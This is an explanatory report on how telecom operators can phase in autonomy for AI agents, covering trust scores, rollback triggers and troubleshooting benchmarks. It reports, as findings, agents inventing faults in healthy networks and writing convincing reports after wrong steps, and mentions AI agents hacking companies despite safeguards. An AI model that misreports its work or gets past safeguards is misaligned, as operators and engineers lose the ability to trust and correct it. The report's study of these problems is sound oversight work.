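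Serious incidents are much rarer than routine actions, so evidence about them builds up slowly. If an operator's agents cause one P1 incident a year on average, they have a 61 per cent chance (e^−0.5) of going two quarters without one and a 37 per cent chance of going a whole year. Ruling out that rate with 95 per cent confidence takes about three years, or 12 quarters, without a P1 incident. If the operator sets NGMN's N at 2 quarters, agents with that rate are more likely than not to pass.

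Operators could shorten the wait by pooling their records. Ten operators running the same agent in similar networks would together gather three years of experience in under four months. In its August report, NGMN encourages operators to share non-sensitive lessons, but the lessons from a city-wide outage caused by an operator's own agent would probably be sensitive.

These calculations assume that the actions are independent and that the agent and its work stay the same. But faults often come in groups. A storm or a bad software release can set off 30 similar faults, and an agent that handles one correctly will probably handle the others correctly too. If all the faults came in such groups, 3,000 actions would amount to about 100 separate trials, and a harm rate of 3 in 100 would remain plausible. Harm comes in groups too, because an agent that misreads one router model's alarms may do so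 on every router of that model in the same night.

Each kind of action should also have its own record. Three thousand clean actions spread evenly over five kinds leave 600 for each, which is only enough to rule out harm rates above 1 in 200. If most of the 3,000 were cell restarts, they provide very little evidence about router changes.

A new model version may behave differently, so a cautious operator would restart the count of actions after each update. With an update every month and 40 actions a day, no version would take more than 1,200 actions. The operator could then not rule out a harm rate of 1 in 400, however long the agent had been running.

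It is even harder to show how an agent responds to rare conditions. If a dangerous combination of faults makes up 1 in 5,000 of the faults an agent sees, there is a 55 per cent chance that a record of 3,000 faults doesn't include it. Waiting for the combination to occur is slow, so the operator has to create it on purpose, in a sandbox or on a digital twin. Even a long record will omit any harm that nobody noticed.

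### Trust scores and certificates

NGMN's August report proposes tying an agent's authority to its record. Under what it calls gradual trust phasing, an operator first runs a system capable of TM Forum's L4 either in canary mode or under human supervision, which makes it effectively L3. The agent then gets more responsibility as trust grows. The operator would need IT systems that support this process, because it has to track what each agent is currently allowed to do.

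Trust scores would be the basis for these moves. NGMN suggests measuring how often an agent's decisions are correct, how often its changes succeed and how often it raises false alarms. An agent that consistently performs well could earn more autonomy, and the operator could also adjust its responsibilities while it is working. A related proposal would give each agent a reputation based on a log of what it committed to do and whether it did it. Recent behaviour would count more than older behaviour, and tiered thresholds would determine which systems the agent may access.

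The idea is attractive because an operator could respond to a poor week without waiting for a quarterly review. However, NGMN doesn't specify a formula or thresholds, and a careless formula could do harm. Suppose an agent performs 990 routine restarts without a mistake and gets 5 of 10 router changes wrong. Its overall success rate is 99.5 per cent, so an operator that grants authority by this average would let it keep changing routers. NGMN wants scores with several dimensions, which would help if one of them is the type of action. The score should also account for the faults an agent hands over, because an agent that passes every difficult fault to an engineer will have a very high success rate.

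Giving less weight to old actions also has a drawback. If an action's weight halves every 30 days and the agent performs 40 actions a day, its whole history counts for no more than about 1,730 new actions, well short of the 3,000 needed to rule out a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. A score weighted this way would reflect a sudden decline quickly, but an operator should also keep the full record to assess rare failures.

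A certificate would let an operator rely partly on tests that somebody else had run. NGMN says the industry is still debating certification, including "AI agent driver's licenses" and how to measure trustworthiness. It found no standard that fully covers the stages from low-trust to high-trust operation. It also notes that an agent that learns during operation may no longer pass a test it once passed.

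Existing schemes mostly grade networks. For example, TM Forum agreed in March 2026 to work with the Chinese research institute CAICT on validating L4 in live networks (Weekly Voice, *TM Forum and CAICT partner to enable live validation*, 2026). An operator could pass such a validation and later replace the agent that made the decisions.

In October 2026 TM Forum and the consultancy Accenture launched a benchmark for certifying trusted AI. TelecomTV's *The week in AI-native telco (3-9 Oct 2026)* (2026) reports that it should give operators "verifiable evidence" that agents' decisions and interactions with each other are trustworthy. The article connects the launch with reports that AI agents had hacked companies and institutions despite their developers' safeguards. Those reports are a good reason not to rely on a model developer's assurances, and a third-party benchmark would be an improvement.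 But it can't cover an operator's own mix of equipment, settings and old faults, so a certified agent would still need at least a period in shadow mode on the network where it will work.

### How fast should operators move?

Hardly anyone in the industry argues publicly for going straight to full autonomy. People disagree about how long each stage should last and whether any closed loops are justified yet.

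According to Foottit, most of Cisco's customers want to check a recommendation before they apply it, and he expects closed loops to come later. Cisco has a commercial interest in this approach because it sells the monitoring and validation tools it requires, but Foottit is also describing what his customers ask for.

Orange's Philippe Ensarguet wants operators to earn trust and show a benefit at each stage of autonomy. RCR Wireless News' *The Agentic Network* (2026) summarises his stages as assisting people, recommending actions, acting within set boundaries and coordinating work across domains. Tomás (2026) reports in *Prioritise AI outcomes over agent numbers, says Orange* that Ensarguet wants operators to show that staff used the AI, that it changed a decision, that the changed decision improved a measure such as repair time, and that the improvement was worth money. He also wants operators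 to decide how they will measure all this before they deploy an agent, which makes it harder to pick a flattering measure afterwards.

This is a stricter test than safety alone, because a safe agent may still be useless. But the test could steer an operator towards riskier work. Orange starts with the uses that promise the most business value, which won't always be the low-risk repairs where NGMN begins automatic action. Ensarguet's answer is to match the controls to the operational risk. He also considers the technology immature, calling it "not even a teenager" in TelecomTV's *Agentic AI “not even a teenager”*.

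Reza Rahnama, who runs BT Group's mobile networks, thinks it is too early for fully closed loops because of the risk of network faults. TahawulTech's *What role will AI Agents play in network operations?*, republished from Mobile World Live, reports his view and those of other panellists. Swisscom's Rudolf Strijkers said his company uses agents only "in very restricted cases". Susan White of the software supplier Netcracker warned that fixing one problem could create ten more elsewhere. Her warning is a reason to monitor other domains as well as the repaired cell during a canary release.

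Luk Bruynseels of Liberty Global accepted that AI is limited today but called it "probably the worst AI that we will ever use". He may well be right, but operators get better AI by replacing the model, and each new version starts with a short track record. Rapid progress therefore leaves operators with less evidence about the agent they are running, even as agents become more capable.

A better argument for moving faster is that engineers make mistakes too. If 1 in every 500 router changes by engineers does harm, 1,500 actions without harm are enough to show that an agent does better, and waiting for 3,000 would prolong the higher rate of harm. Most operators would first have to count their own engineers' errors to use this argument, and the comparison is only fair if the agent and the engineers handle the same mix of faults.

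The cautious side has the better case for changes that can affect a whole city, because no operator could quickly gather enough evidence about them. For small actions that are easy to reverse, a few months of results without problems can be decent evidence, and waiting for approval harms customers.

### When should an agent go back a stage?

At least one equipment maker has already had to take some authority back from agents. Ericsson's Hassan Iftikhar described an attempt to let agents make operational decisions autonomously as "a bit of a step too far", according to the trade publication Capacity. His team then had to build guardrails to limit what the agents could do. It is better to agree in advance on what would trigger a reduction in an agent's authority, because after an incident the people who championed the agent will be tempted to explain the incident away.

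A serious incident is the clearest reason to reduce an agent's authority. If an agent's action causes a P1 incident, the operator should immediately require human approval for that type of action again, even before anyone knows whether the incident was bad luck. Requiring approval slows some repairs for a few weeks, but a second outage could cut off emergency calls.

When harm is minor, an operator can judge an agent by how often it occurs. An agent with an acceptable harm rate of 1 in 1,000 actions has a 39 per cent chance of doing harm at least once in 500 actions, so one bad restart is weak evidence against it. The chance of three or more harmful actions is only 1.4 per cent. An operator could therefore investigate after one and withdraw the permission after three.

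Other triggers for reducing an agent's authority don't require harm. At level 4, NGMN wants drift or a breach of the agent's safety limits to lead automatically to quarantine or rollback. An agent should probably also return to an earlier stage if the operator finds that a rollback would have failed, since it was allowed to act only because its actions could be undone. New router software or a new radio band may also justify the move, because the agent's record predates the change to the network.

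A model update is the most common case and the easiest to overlook, because the agent keeps its name and permissions. NGMN wants an agent's identity to be permanent so that its reputation can follow it. After an update, the agent could therefore keep a good reputation that was based on the old model's performance. To prevent this, reputation should be tied to a specific combination of model, instructions and tools.

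Collecting all the evidence again after every update would be safe but laborious. It takes less work to keep the old version in charge and run the new one in shadow mode. Both versions receive the same faults, so engineers only have to review the cases in which their proposed actions differ, perhaps 40 out of 3,000. If the actions never differ in 3,000 cases, and the old version had 3,000 clean actions, the operator can be at least 90 per cent confident that the new version's harm rate is below 2 in 1,000. This again assumes independent cases and a similar mix of faults. A language model may also produce different actions when given the same fault twice, so the operator should first measure how often this happens with the old version.

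The comparison works only if the supplier announces its updates and keeps the old version available during the comparison. An agent that learns continuously from its own work has no fixed old version to compare with. NGMN lists continuous learning among the matters still under debate. Until the industry settles the question, an operator can let the agent collect lessons but apply them only in scheduled updates, each run in shadow mode first.

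## How does an agent troubleshoot a fault, and how often is it right?

Following a single fault from complaint to repair helps show where an agent's reasoning tends to fail, which its accuracy record does not. NGMN's August report outlines a troubleshooting workflow as a target for TM Forum L4. A cross-domain agent receives the ticket and passes the investigation to specialised agents for each part of the network. NGMN gives no measurements of how well this works. Researchers have tested similar agents on simulated and recorded faults, with scores ranging from about 5 to 94 out of 100, depending on the model and the test.

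### From a ticket to a repair

Suppose the ticket for the motorway fault comes from a haulage company whose drivers keep losing calls near one junction. The cross-domain agent turns the complaint into the task of finding out why calls have been dropping there since early morning. It can choose a specialist by reading "agent cards", which list each agent's role, skills and supported tasks. It starts with the RAN fault agent, which splits the work between sub-agents, perhaps one for alarms and one for handover counters. The sub-agents can pass their findings directly to each other.

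A language model only produces text, so a sub-agent needs tool calls to look at the network. The model writes the name of a tool and its parameters, for example to request the handover failures of cell 12 since midnight. Ordinary software runs the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes its next step. Wang, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) describe this cycle in *A Network Arena for Benchmarking AI Agents on Network Troubleshooting* and note that more elaborate agents follow the same principle.

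The model may also lack specific knowledge, such as how one vendor's base stations record a failed handover. With retrieval, a search program compares the current alarms with a library of manuals, specifications and old incident reports, and copies the closest passages into the model's input. *Large Language Models (LLMs) for Telecom Root Cause Analysis (RCA)* (Zhou, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) recommends this to reduce hallucination. Retrieval won't help if the search finds the procedure for an older software version. An agent's memory of past cases can also mislead it. *A Tutorial on Cognitive Biases in Agentic AI-Driven 6G Autonomous Networks* (Chergui, Rezazadeh and colleagues, 2025) warns that an agent may favour recent logs over a fuller history, so after a week of antenna faults it may be too quick to blame an antenna.

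A knowledge graph can record the items in a particular network and the relations between them, which general equipment manuals don't cover. For example, it can record that cell 12 connects through router 7, which also serves cell 13. An agent can follow these relations from a symptom to equipment that has raised no alarm. If the graph is out of date, the agent may end up at the wrong router.

In NGMN's example, the RAN agent returns a root cause "with only limited confidence". Suppose it attributes the fault to a wrong handover threshold in the neighbouring cell. The cross-domain agent then queries the core agent, which attributes the fault to a core server that answers handover messages late. NGMN gives no confidence values, so suppose the RAN agent reports 60 per cent and the core agent 70. Choosing the diagnosis with the higher confidence would be a mistake here because both are wrong.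 It's also risky in general, since the agents may use different models, and a diagnosis that one model rates at 70 per cent may be less likely to be correct than one that another model rates at 60.

NGMN has the cross-domain agent correlate the findings and settle conflicts according to the operator's policies. A sensible method is to look for evidence that distinguishes the two explanations. An overloaded core server should disturb handovers across the city, but only the cells near the junction have trouble. A wrong threshold should appear in the change log, but nobody has changed that setting for months. The agent then consults the knowledge graph, finds that the affected cells share a router, and asks the transport agent, which discovers the data loss and the overnight change. A worse agent might look only for evidence that supports the first answer it received, which Chergui and colleagues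 call confirmation bias.

The agent can now restore the old router setting, after whatever checks and approvals the operator requires. If the cause had been a damaged cable, a field engineer would have to visit the site, with help from a copilot. Either way, the agent still has to verify the recovery. If the fault was dropping 5 per cent of calls and the repair did nothing, there would still be almost a 5 per cent chance of 60 calls in a row without a drop. Even 60 calls may take a while to observe at four in the morning, when traffic is light.

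The workflow can also start without a ticket, with the RAN agent detecting the fault itself. It then calls in the cross-domain agent only if it can't resolve the fault alone.

### The same fault at four stages

How much of this work an engineer sees depends on the agent's authority. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey of language models in network and IT operations, describe authority as a ladder. Each rung has its own tools for reading, tools for making changes, and checks that the agent can't bypass. They also separate permission to draft a change from permission to apply it. For the motorway fault, four rungs might look like this:

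| Stage | What the agent does | What the engineer sees | What the engineer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary only | Gathers the ticket, alarms and similar past cases | Calls dropping since 02:10, mostly in handovers with one neighbour, no alarms there | What to investigate, what the cause is and how to fix it |
| Recommendation | Investigates with read-only tools | The suspected router change, the evidence for it and a proposed repair | Whether the agent is right, and whether to make the change herself |
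| Approved action | Prepares the exact command and another to undo it | The old and new settings and the cells they affect | Whether this change may go ahead now |
| Action under human watch | Restores the setting and rereads the counters | A notice that the change has begun, then the live drop rate | Whether to stop or undo it |

A summary can mislead the engineer by leaving something out. If it covers only radio alarms, she will probably start with the radio equipment. With a recommendation, she can check the evidence before anything happens, but she starts from the agent's answer and may not think of another. At the approval stage, she has to check both the command and the diagnosis, because a valid command can rest on a wrong diagnosis. The accuracy of the diagnosis matters most under human watch, because a wrong change can affect callers before she has read the notice.

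### Finding the cause when all the evidence is there

An agent has to find the cause, choose a suitable repair and carry it out safely. It could succeed at one step and fail at the next. In the motorway case, the transport team may have changed the router setting to close a security hole, in which case restoring the old value would reopen it. The agent could also choose the right repair and apply it to the wrong router. Most of the tests check only whether the agent finds the cause.

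The simplest tests give a model all the evidence at once. *Reasoning Language Models for Root Cause Analysis in 5G Wireless Networks* (Sana, Piovesan and colleagues, 2025) introduced TeleLogs, a set of multiple-choice problems based on simulated drive tests. In each problem, a car passes several 5G base stations, its download speed falls below 600 megabits per second, and the model has to pick one of eight causes. The model makes no tool calls, so TeleLogs tests its reasoning but not its ability to gather evidence.

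Zhou and colleagues show how a model can work through a similar problem with seven possible causes. The car never went faster than 38 km/h, changed cell only once, stayed within 86 metres of the serving cell and received enough radio capacity. These four checks rule out four causes. Of the remaining three, a badly tilted antenna fits the data well. The antenna is 30 metres up and points down by 39 degrees in total, so the centre of its beam meets the ground only about 37 metres away. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on worked answers like this one, which all present the evidence in the same layout. They report that the model was more accurate and made more consistent decisions than the methods they compared it to.

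General-purpose models can do poorly on these problems. In January 2026 the *Open Telco Leaderboard Dataset* listed a score of 38 out of 100 for gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. With only 100 questions, the model's true success rate could be from about 28 to 48 per cent. GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, reports that the highest TeleLogs score in its second round of benchmarks came from a version of Google's Gemma that AT&T had adapted to telecoms. AT&T has also released OTel 2.0, a Gemma model trained further on 400 billion telecom-specific tokens (short pieces of text). According to Powell in *AT&T's OTel 2.0 is now live*, OTel 2.0 leads the overall leaderboard.

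Specialised training clearly helps, and it may be cheaper than using a larger model. But a model trained to choose among eight causes could still misdiagnose a fault with a different cause.

### Finding the cause by investigating

Tests of agents are closer to an engineer's job, because the agent has to decide what to look at. Wang and colleagues built NIKA, which injects faults into emulated networks that run real routing software on virtual devices. *FaulT-Bench* (Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues, 2026) uses the same emulator and adds written tickets, many of them wrong. *CTBench* replays recorded output from real equipment made by several vendors. *TelcoAgent-Bench* (Bariah, Mefgouda and colleagues, 2026) tests whether small models follow a prescribed troubleshooting procedure.

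| Test | Setting | Models | Main result | What it scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIKA, by Wang and colleagues, December 2025 | 150 faults in emulated networks | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5 detected 89% of faults, located 69% and named the cause of 55% | Cause |
| TelcoAgent-Bench, by Bariah and colleagues, April 2026 | About 1,470 cases from 49 templates | Eight small open models | The best model followed the exact procedure in 30% of cases | Procedure and final report |
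| FaulT-Bench, by Tseng and colleagues, August 2026 | 200 tickets on eight emulated networks | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 | Average of 0.93 out of 1 on real faults with accurate tickets | Cause and written repair |
| *CTBench*, August 2026 | 126 faults, replayed from recordings | GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Qwen3.7-Max, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.5 fully right on 48%, human experts on 81% | Cause and evidence |

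In the table, GPT-5 named the cause of 55 per cent of the faults in NIKA but averaged 0.94 on the real faults in FaulT-Bench, with similar tools. This is partly because it started with an accurate ticket in FaulT-Bench but had no user's report in NIKA. The faults and the marking also differed. NIKA compares answers with fixed labels, whereas FaulT-Bench uses a second language model that can give partial credit. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the faults and of what the agent knew at the start.

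In NIKA, GPT-5 located 97 per cent of link failures but only 58 per cent of faults that involved overloaded resources. In the harder cases it tended to give vague answers such as "transient congestion", even when the measurements showed clear signs of a deeper cause. Faults also became harder to locate as Wang and colleagues enlarged the networks from an average of 11 devices to 101. A national operator may have tens of thousands of base stations, although its agents would normally search only a small part of the network at a time.

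*CTBench* has the most realistic evidence of the four and tests the newest models. Fifteen senior engineers wrote its tasks from real maintenance cases. To be fully right, an agent must name every affected device, the faulty part of each and the cause. GPT-5.5 did this for 60 of the 126 faults (48 per cent), compared with 35 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 25 per cent for Qwen3.7-Max and 17 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Scores are higher with partial credit. GPT-5.5's list of causes overlapped with the correct list by 75 per cent on average, but the overlap for locations was only 64 per cent. An agent that identifies the right kind of fault but names the wrong device could try to repair a healthy router.

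The comparison probably favours the human experts slightly. The engineers who built the test discarded any fault on which the author and the reviewer couldn't agree, which may have removed cases that experts also find hard. The human experts also took 40 to 60 minutes per task. GPT-5.5 could probably score higher than 48 per cent, because it ran at a medium setting with one attempt at each task. Still, a gap of 33 percentage points is large, and an operator would have trouble justifying closed loops for faults like these with such a score.

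Better access to data might narrow the gap. The researchers tested 19 of the faults both with the most informative command working and with it unavailable, which left the agent only indirect evidence. GPT-5.5 solved 14 with the command and 7 without it, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved 14 either way. The sample is small, but the results suggest that some failures came from limits on the data available to the agent.

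*CTBench* also checks whether an agent gathered the evidence that experts consider necessary. In 47 of its 60 correct diagnoses, GPT-5.5 skipped at least one expected check. The marking is strict, since a check counts only if the agent runs an exact command on an exact device, and an agent may reach a sound conclusion another way. But an engineer who has to approve a repair needs to see why the agent ruled out other causes, and a correct guess doesn't show that.

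Wang and colleagues also mention results from live use. At Alibaba Cloud, a system called BiAn located the faulty device with 95.5 per cent accuracy across 357 incidents, and Meta uses a system called Confucius for broader network management. Both run on data-centre networks and the links between them, which have no radio cells or customers moving between cells. The Alibaba figure is for finding the faulty device, not the cause of the fault. Neither company has published its incidents, so outsiders can't repeat the evaluation. The results do show that agents can be useful in large working networks, at least when built for that network.

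### When nothing is wrong

All of these figures come from cases where there was a fault to find. Customers also complain about faults that don't exist or that lie in their own phones. To test how agents handle such complaints, Tseng and colleagues wrote 72 tickets describing faults in networks that were working normally. The agents still reported a fault in 17 per cent of the runs in which they gave an answer.

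The logs show that the agents usually disproved the symptom reported in the ticket, but then kept looking until they found a harmless oddity and presented it as the cause. SADE, the agent with the most troubleshooting playbooks, did this most often, in 24 per cent of its answers. Claude Code, which used the same model without the playbooks, did it in 11 per cent. The playbooks apparently gave SADE more things to suspect.

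The share of false faults rose to 47 per cent when the researchers made the tickets vague by removing device names and addresses and making the writer sound unsure. Claude Code now did worst, with false faults in 74 per cent of its answers, and it ran out of time in about half of its runs. Tickets that confidently stated a wrong claim did much less harm, because the agents could check the claim and reject it.

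This matters for NGMN's workflow, which can start from a customer's complaint. Suppose 300 of an operator's 1,000 tickets are about problems that aren't in the network. If the agent invents a fault in 17 per cent of those 300, it will make 51 false diagnoses. An agent that only makes recommendations would waste engineers' time on them, but one in a closed loop might change settings in a working network. An operator should include healthy networks in its own tests and count "no fault found" as a correct answer. The agent also needs a rule for when to stop looking for a fault.

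### Would it give the same answer twice?

Tseng and colleagues ran each agent three times on every ticket to measure how much its answers varied. In 8 per cent of agent-ticket pairs, the score differed by at least half the scale between runs.

An average success rate can hide how consistently an agent solves the same fault. Suppose two agents each solve an average of 80 out of 100 faults. Agent A always solves the same 80 and fails on the other 20, while agent B has an 80 per cent chance of solving any fault on each attempt. If the operator runs each agent three times on all 100 faults, agent A solves 80 of them in all three runs, while agent B solves only about 51 in all three (0.8³ = 0.512).

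The operator can find out which faults agent A can't handle and send those to engineers. With agent B, the operator could run each diagnosis three times and take the majority answer, which would be right about 90 per cent of the time if the runs were independent. Majority voting wouldn't help with agent A. *CTBench* gave each model one attempt per task, so its results don't show which agent GPT-5.5 resembles.

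Bariah and colleagues tested whether agents handle variations of a fault consistently. They made 30 versions of each of 49 scenarios, with different measurements but the same correct procedure. The best model, Granite-3.3-8B, followed the procedure exactly in 30 per cent of cases, and with at most one deviation in 45 per cent. The models were small, with about 3 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones would probably do better. Some changes to the order of the steps are also harmless.

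More worryingly, the models' final reports closely resembled the reference reports even when the steps were wrong. The English reports scored between 0.82 and 0.89 on a scale where 1 means identical meaning. A well-written report is therefore weak evidence that the agent did the work properly, and an engineer reviewing it should also check the log of tool calls.

### Ten steps in a row

Errors also accumulate over long investigations. If an agent needs ten steps and gets each one right 98 per cent of the time, the chance that all ten are right is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82 per cent. With 30 steps, it falls to 55 per cent. By this arithmetic, an agent that seems almost perfect at each step would still fail on many complicated faults.

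However, this calculation assumes that one wrong step makes the whole task fail, and in practice an agent can check a result and try again. Suppose a check after each step catches 90 per cent of errors, and a second attempt is right 98 per cent of the time. The chance of an uncorrected error at each step drops from 2 per cent to about 0.24 per cent, including 0.2 percentage points from errors the check misses. All ten steps then succeed about 98 per cent of the time. A check that catches only half of the errors still raises the ten-step success rate to 90 per cent.

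The benefit depends on the second attempt being independent of the first, but a model that misread a counter may well misread it again. If second attempts succeed only half the time, even the better check gives 90 per cent accuracy rather than 98.

Wang and colleagues' results suggest that an agent's reasoning mistakes are harder to catch than its failed tool calls. GPT-5 made about 28 tool calls per incident, and only 0.7 per cent of its calls failed. If the failures were spread evenly, about 18 per cent of incidents would include at least one. A failed call is easy to correct because the agent receives an error message and can call the tool again. Yet GPT-5 missed the cause of 45 per cent of the faults. Most of its mistakes must therefore have come from choosing the wrong things to examine or from misinterpreting the results, which produces no error message.

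Retrying is also much safer during diagnosis than during repair. Reading the wrong counter wastes a few seconds, but restarting the wrong router cuts off calls, and a second attempt can't bring them back. The ten-step calculation is therefore too pessimistic for an agent that only investigates, and more relevant to one that makes several changes in a row.

### Choosing a repair and carrying it out

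Among the tests in the table, only FaulT-Bench scores the repair separately. The agents described their repairs in words, and a language model judged whether they would work, giving half marks for incomplete ones. The average score was between 0.90 and 0.95 out of 1, depending on whether the ticket was accurate or blamed the wrong device or cause. Many of these repairs follow almost directly from the diagnosis, such as correcting a computer's network mask (the setting that tells it which addresses are local). The score is weaker evidence of how well agents repair faults that have several possible fixes, such as a router change that both dropped calls and closed a security hole.

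Describing a repair is also easier than writing the configuration for it. GSMA's TeleYAML benchmark measures how well models turn an intent into configuration, and GSMA reports that every model scored low. So an agent that names the right repair may still produce a faulty command. Operators can reduce this risk by giving agents a fixed set of prepared commands, but then they can handle only the repairs that someone foresaw.

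None of the four agent tests applies a repair and measures what happens next. *CTBench* replays recordings, so its agents can't change anything. Bariah and colleagues only simulate configuration changes and leave the full loop of acting and checking to future work. Wang and colleagues explain that such tests are difficult to build because the examiner has to establish that a repair works and wouldn't disrupt the rest of the network. They plan to add Batfish, an existing program that can check a proposed configuration against a model of the network.

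The survey *LLM-Powered Agentic AI for 5G/6G Networks* (2026) finds that existing benchmarks also barely represent real-time constraints or interactions between domains. The motorway fault depends on such an interaction.

Bilal and colleagues reach a similar conclusion after reviewing research up to August 2026. They find comparatively strong evidence for agents that read data and diagnose faults with tools, and much less complete evidence for agents that change configurations or run closed loops. This supports giving agents wide access to read-only tools now. Hardly anyone has properly tested agents on repairs, so the weaker evidence doesn't show that they are bad at making them.

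Zhou and colleagues describe a training method that could also be used to test agents. After the model proposes a diagnosis and a repair, a simulator or digital twin applies the repair and measures whether throughput, lost data or failed handovers improve. A fair test would also have to measure neighbouring cells, because an agent can stop calls dropping in one cell by moving traffic to another that is already full.

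## How is autonomy phased in for capacity planning and predictive operations?

Capacity planning and predictive operations rarely give feedback as quickly as a repair does, and their decisions vary much more in speed and cost. A base station chooses how to encode its radio signal every few milliseconds, whereas an operator may need many months to plan and build a mast. The operator can reset a radio parameter in seconds but can't easily reverse a decision to build a mast. It therefore has to decide separately how much authority to give an agent for each kind of action.

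### From starting software to building a mast

The table orders common actions from the easiest to undo to the hardest. The last column is a suggestion, not an industry standard.

| Action | How to undo it | Cost of a needless action | Reasonable authority for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start another copy of a core program | Shut it down once its users have left | Some computing power | Acts alone, up to a set number of copies |
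| Change a radio parameter, such as antenna tilt | Restore the old value | Weak signal or dropped calls for some minutes | Acts alone within fixed limits |
| Switch a cell off to save energy | Switch it on again | Slow connections, or a gap in coverage | Acts alone only where another cell covers the area |
| Send a crew | Call it back before it arrives | A wasted visit, and a later one elsewhere | Recommends, and a dispatcher approves |
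| Build a site | Sell or move the equipment at a loss | Much of the price of the site | Forecasts and compares options, and planners decide |

*AgentxGCore* (2026) describes an agent that makes the first kind of decision. It receives a forecast of traffic over the next 10 seconds and decides whether to start another copy of the program that forwards customers' data through the core. Only users who haven't connected yet go to the new copy, so an unnecessary one wastes computing power but doesn't disturb anyone's connection. The paper tests the agent with 21 to 89 simulated users, and with larger and smaller language models to see how size affects response speed. If a model takes 6 seconds to answer, most of the 10-second forecast has passed before the new copy starts. A fixed rule that adds a copy whenever the predicted load passes a limit would respond at once, so an agent may be safe enough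 for this job but may not be needed. NGMN's March report still leaves proactive scaling until its level 4.

Switching off a cell is nearly as easy to reverse but harder to judge. At night, an operator can switch off a cell that only adds capacity, as long as another cell covers the same area. But a cell that is off can't measure demand, so the agent has to infer from neighbouring cells when to switch it back on. If the agent misses a rise in demand, such as during a street festival, customers have slow connections until the cell is back on.

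The right balance between energy and performance also depends on the situation. In a blackout, most people would prefer a slow connection that lasts to a fast one that fails when the battery runs out. The US operator T‑Mobile (2026) says its automation conserved backup batteries during a winter storm and kept sites online for more than 250,000 extra minutes in total. It doesn't say how many sites this covers, so it's unclear how much longer a typical site lasted.

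### Fast controllers and slow agents

Much radio tuning happens too fast for a person to approve. Operators can run it on a RAN intelligent controller, a platform for small applications that adjust the radio network. Applications called xApps make near-real-time adjustments, while rApps work more slowly, setting policies and handling longer-term optimization. NGMN's August report, however, describes rApps as near-real-time.

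A language-model agent belongs in the slower part of network control. The radio agents that Pellejero and colleagues describe read indicators that typically arrive every 15 minutes. In that time, a controller that acts every 10 milliseconds makes 90,000 decisions. Neither an agent nor an engineer can check each one, but the operator can approve the range within which the controller may act.

The operator then increases autonomy by widening the range. For example, it might first let the software tilt an antenna up to 1 degree from the planned angle, then allow 3 degrees after several weeks without a rise in dropped calls. Such limits matter most when the software makes many changes in a short time. T‑Mobile's automation made more than 30,000 antenna adjustments during the winter storm, and engineers could hardly have reviewed each one while sites were losing power.

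Agents can call these radio applications (rApps) as tools, but NGMN notes that rApps often improve one measure in isolation. An agent is probably better suited to watching the other measures, and changing the goals when they get worse, than to doing the tuning itself.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built an agent with this division of labour in *Leveraging AI Agents for Autonomous Networks* and tested it on link adaptation. A base station sends data in blocks, and for each block it chooses how many bits to pack into the signal and how much error protection to add. Packing in more bits raises the speed, but more blocks arrive damaged. The usual method, outer-loop link adaptation (OLLA), looks up a setting for the measured signal quality, then corrects it based on which recent blocks arrived intact. It can take dozens of blocks to adapt.

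The agent tries to adapt before errors occur. A small neural network uses the last 100 transmission intervals to forecast errors over the next five. Another program finds the five most similar past situations, and a third picks one of 28 settings, at most two steps less cautious than those situations indicate. If more than 0.1 per cent of blocks fail, a fixed rule forces a more cautious setting. The system runs as an xApp on the base station's computer and takes 1.2 to 2.8 milliseconds.

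The language model runs in the cloud as an rApp. It turns an instruction such as "prioritize reliability" into three weights, for errors, speed and delay, which add up to 1, but it never chooses a setting. Poorly chosen weights could make the connection slower or less reliable, but the fixed rule would still apply.

Wu and colleagues compared the agent with OLLA in a laboratory, using two commercial phones. They ran each scenario five times for five minutes, once with speed as the goal and once with reliability:

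| Version | Speed (megabits per second) | Blocks with errors |
|---|---|---|
| OLLA | 308.4 | 0.059% |
| Full agent | 320.7 | 0.009% |
| Agent without forecasts | 305.0 | 0.081% |
| Agent without similar past cases | 311.5 | 0.012% |

The full agent was 4 per cent faster than OLLA and cut errors by 85 per cent. The error reduction is less dramatic than it sounds because OLLA's average error rate, despite some spikes, already met the 0.1 per cent target that Wu and colleagues give for highly reliable services. Without forecasts, the agent did worse than OLLA on both measures, so the gain depends on the small forecasting network. Wu and colleagues didn't test the agent without its language model, so that model's contribution is unknown. The signal varied by only about 1 decibel. OLLA should have more trouble keeping up in a moving car, but errors would also be harder to forecast.

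Fast neural networks have also done well with live traffic. Ericsson (2026) reports on large-scale trials of its link-adaptation software in T‑Mobile's network. The software is a fast controller, not a language-model agent. It raised download throughput by up to 15 per cent and the data carried per unit of spectrum by close to 10 per cent, compared with older rule-based methods. The throughput figure is a best case, and Ericsson, which sells the software, doesn't give the number of cells or the length of the trials. It does say that the results matched earlier tests in smaller areas, which an operator would want to see when expanding a canary release.

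Agents that work on slower timescales are at an earlier stage. TelecomTV's *Vivo Brazil puts Ericsson's Agentic rApp as a Service to the test* describes a service that turns engineers' plain-language requests into instructions for an agentic system. Verizon plans to deploy Ericsson's controller across the United States and to test rApps that detect unusual cells, explain the cause and adjust settings, according to TelecomTV's *The week in AI-native telco (31 Oct-6 Nov 2026)* (2026). These are tests and plans, so operators don't yet know whether the reasoning layer improves on the controllers beneath it.

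### Preparing for crowds

Some operators already use AI in live networks to anticipate demand from public events. Deutsche Telekom's *AI agents for mobile network* (2025) describes how the company's RAN Guardian does this in Germany. One agent searches online directories and social media for upcoming events and estimates their size. Another checks whether nearby antennas have enough capacity and monitors their load during the event. A third carries out changes, such as reallocating network resources, and records the results.

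For the Carnival season in February 2026, the system identified about 130 events with more than 10,000 expected visitors each. According to Geelen, it checked all 611 mobile sites that served them. Only 5 sites reached peak load, and the system adjusted them during the events. Checking the other 606 did little harm because a remote check costs almost nothing, whereas sending a temporary mast to every site would have been very expensive. Deutsche Telekom's figures don't show how the 5 busy sites would have performed without the adjustments.

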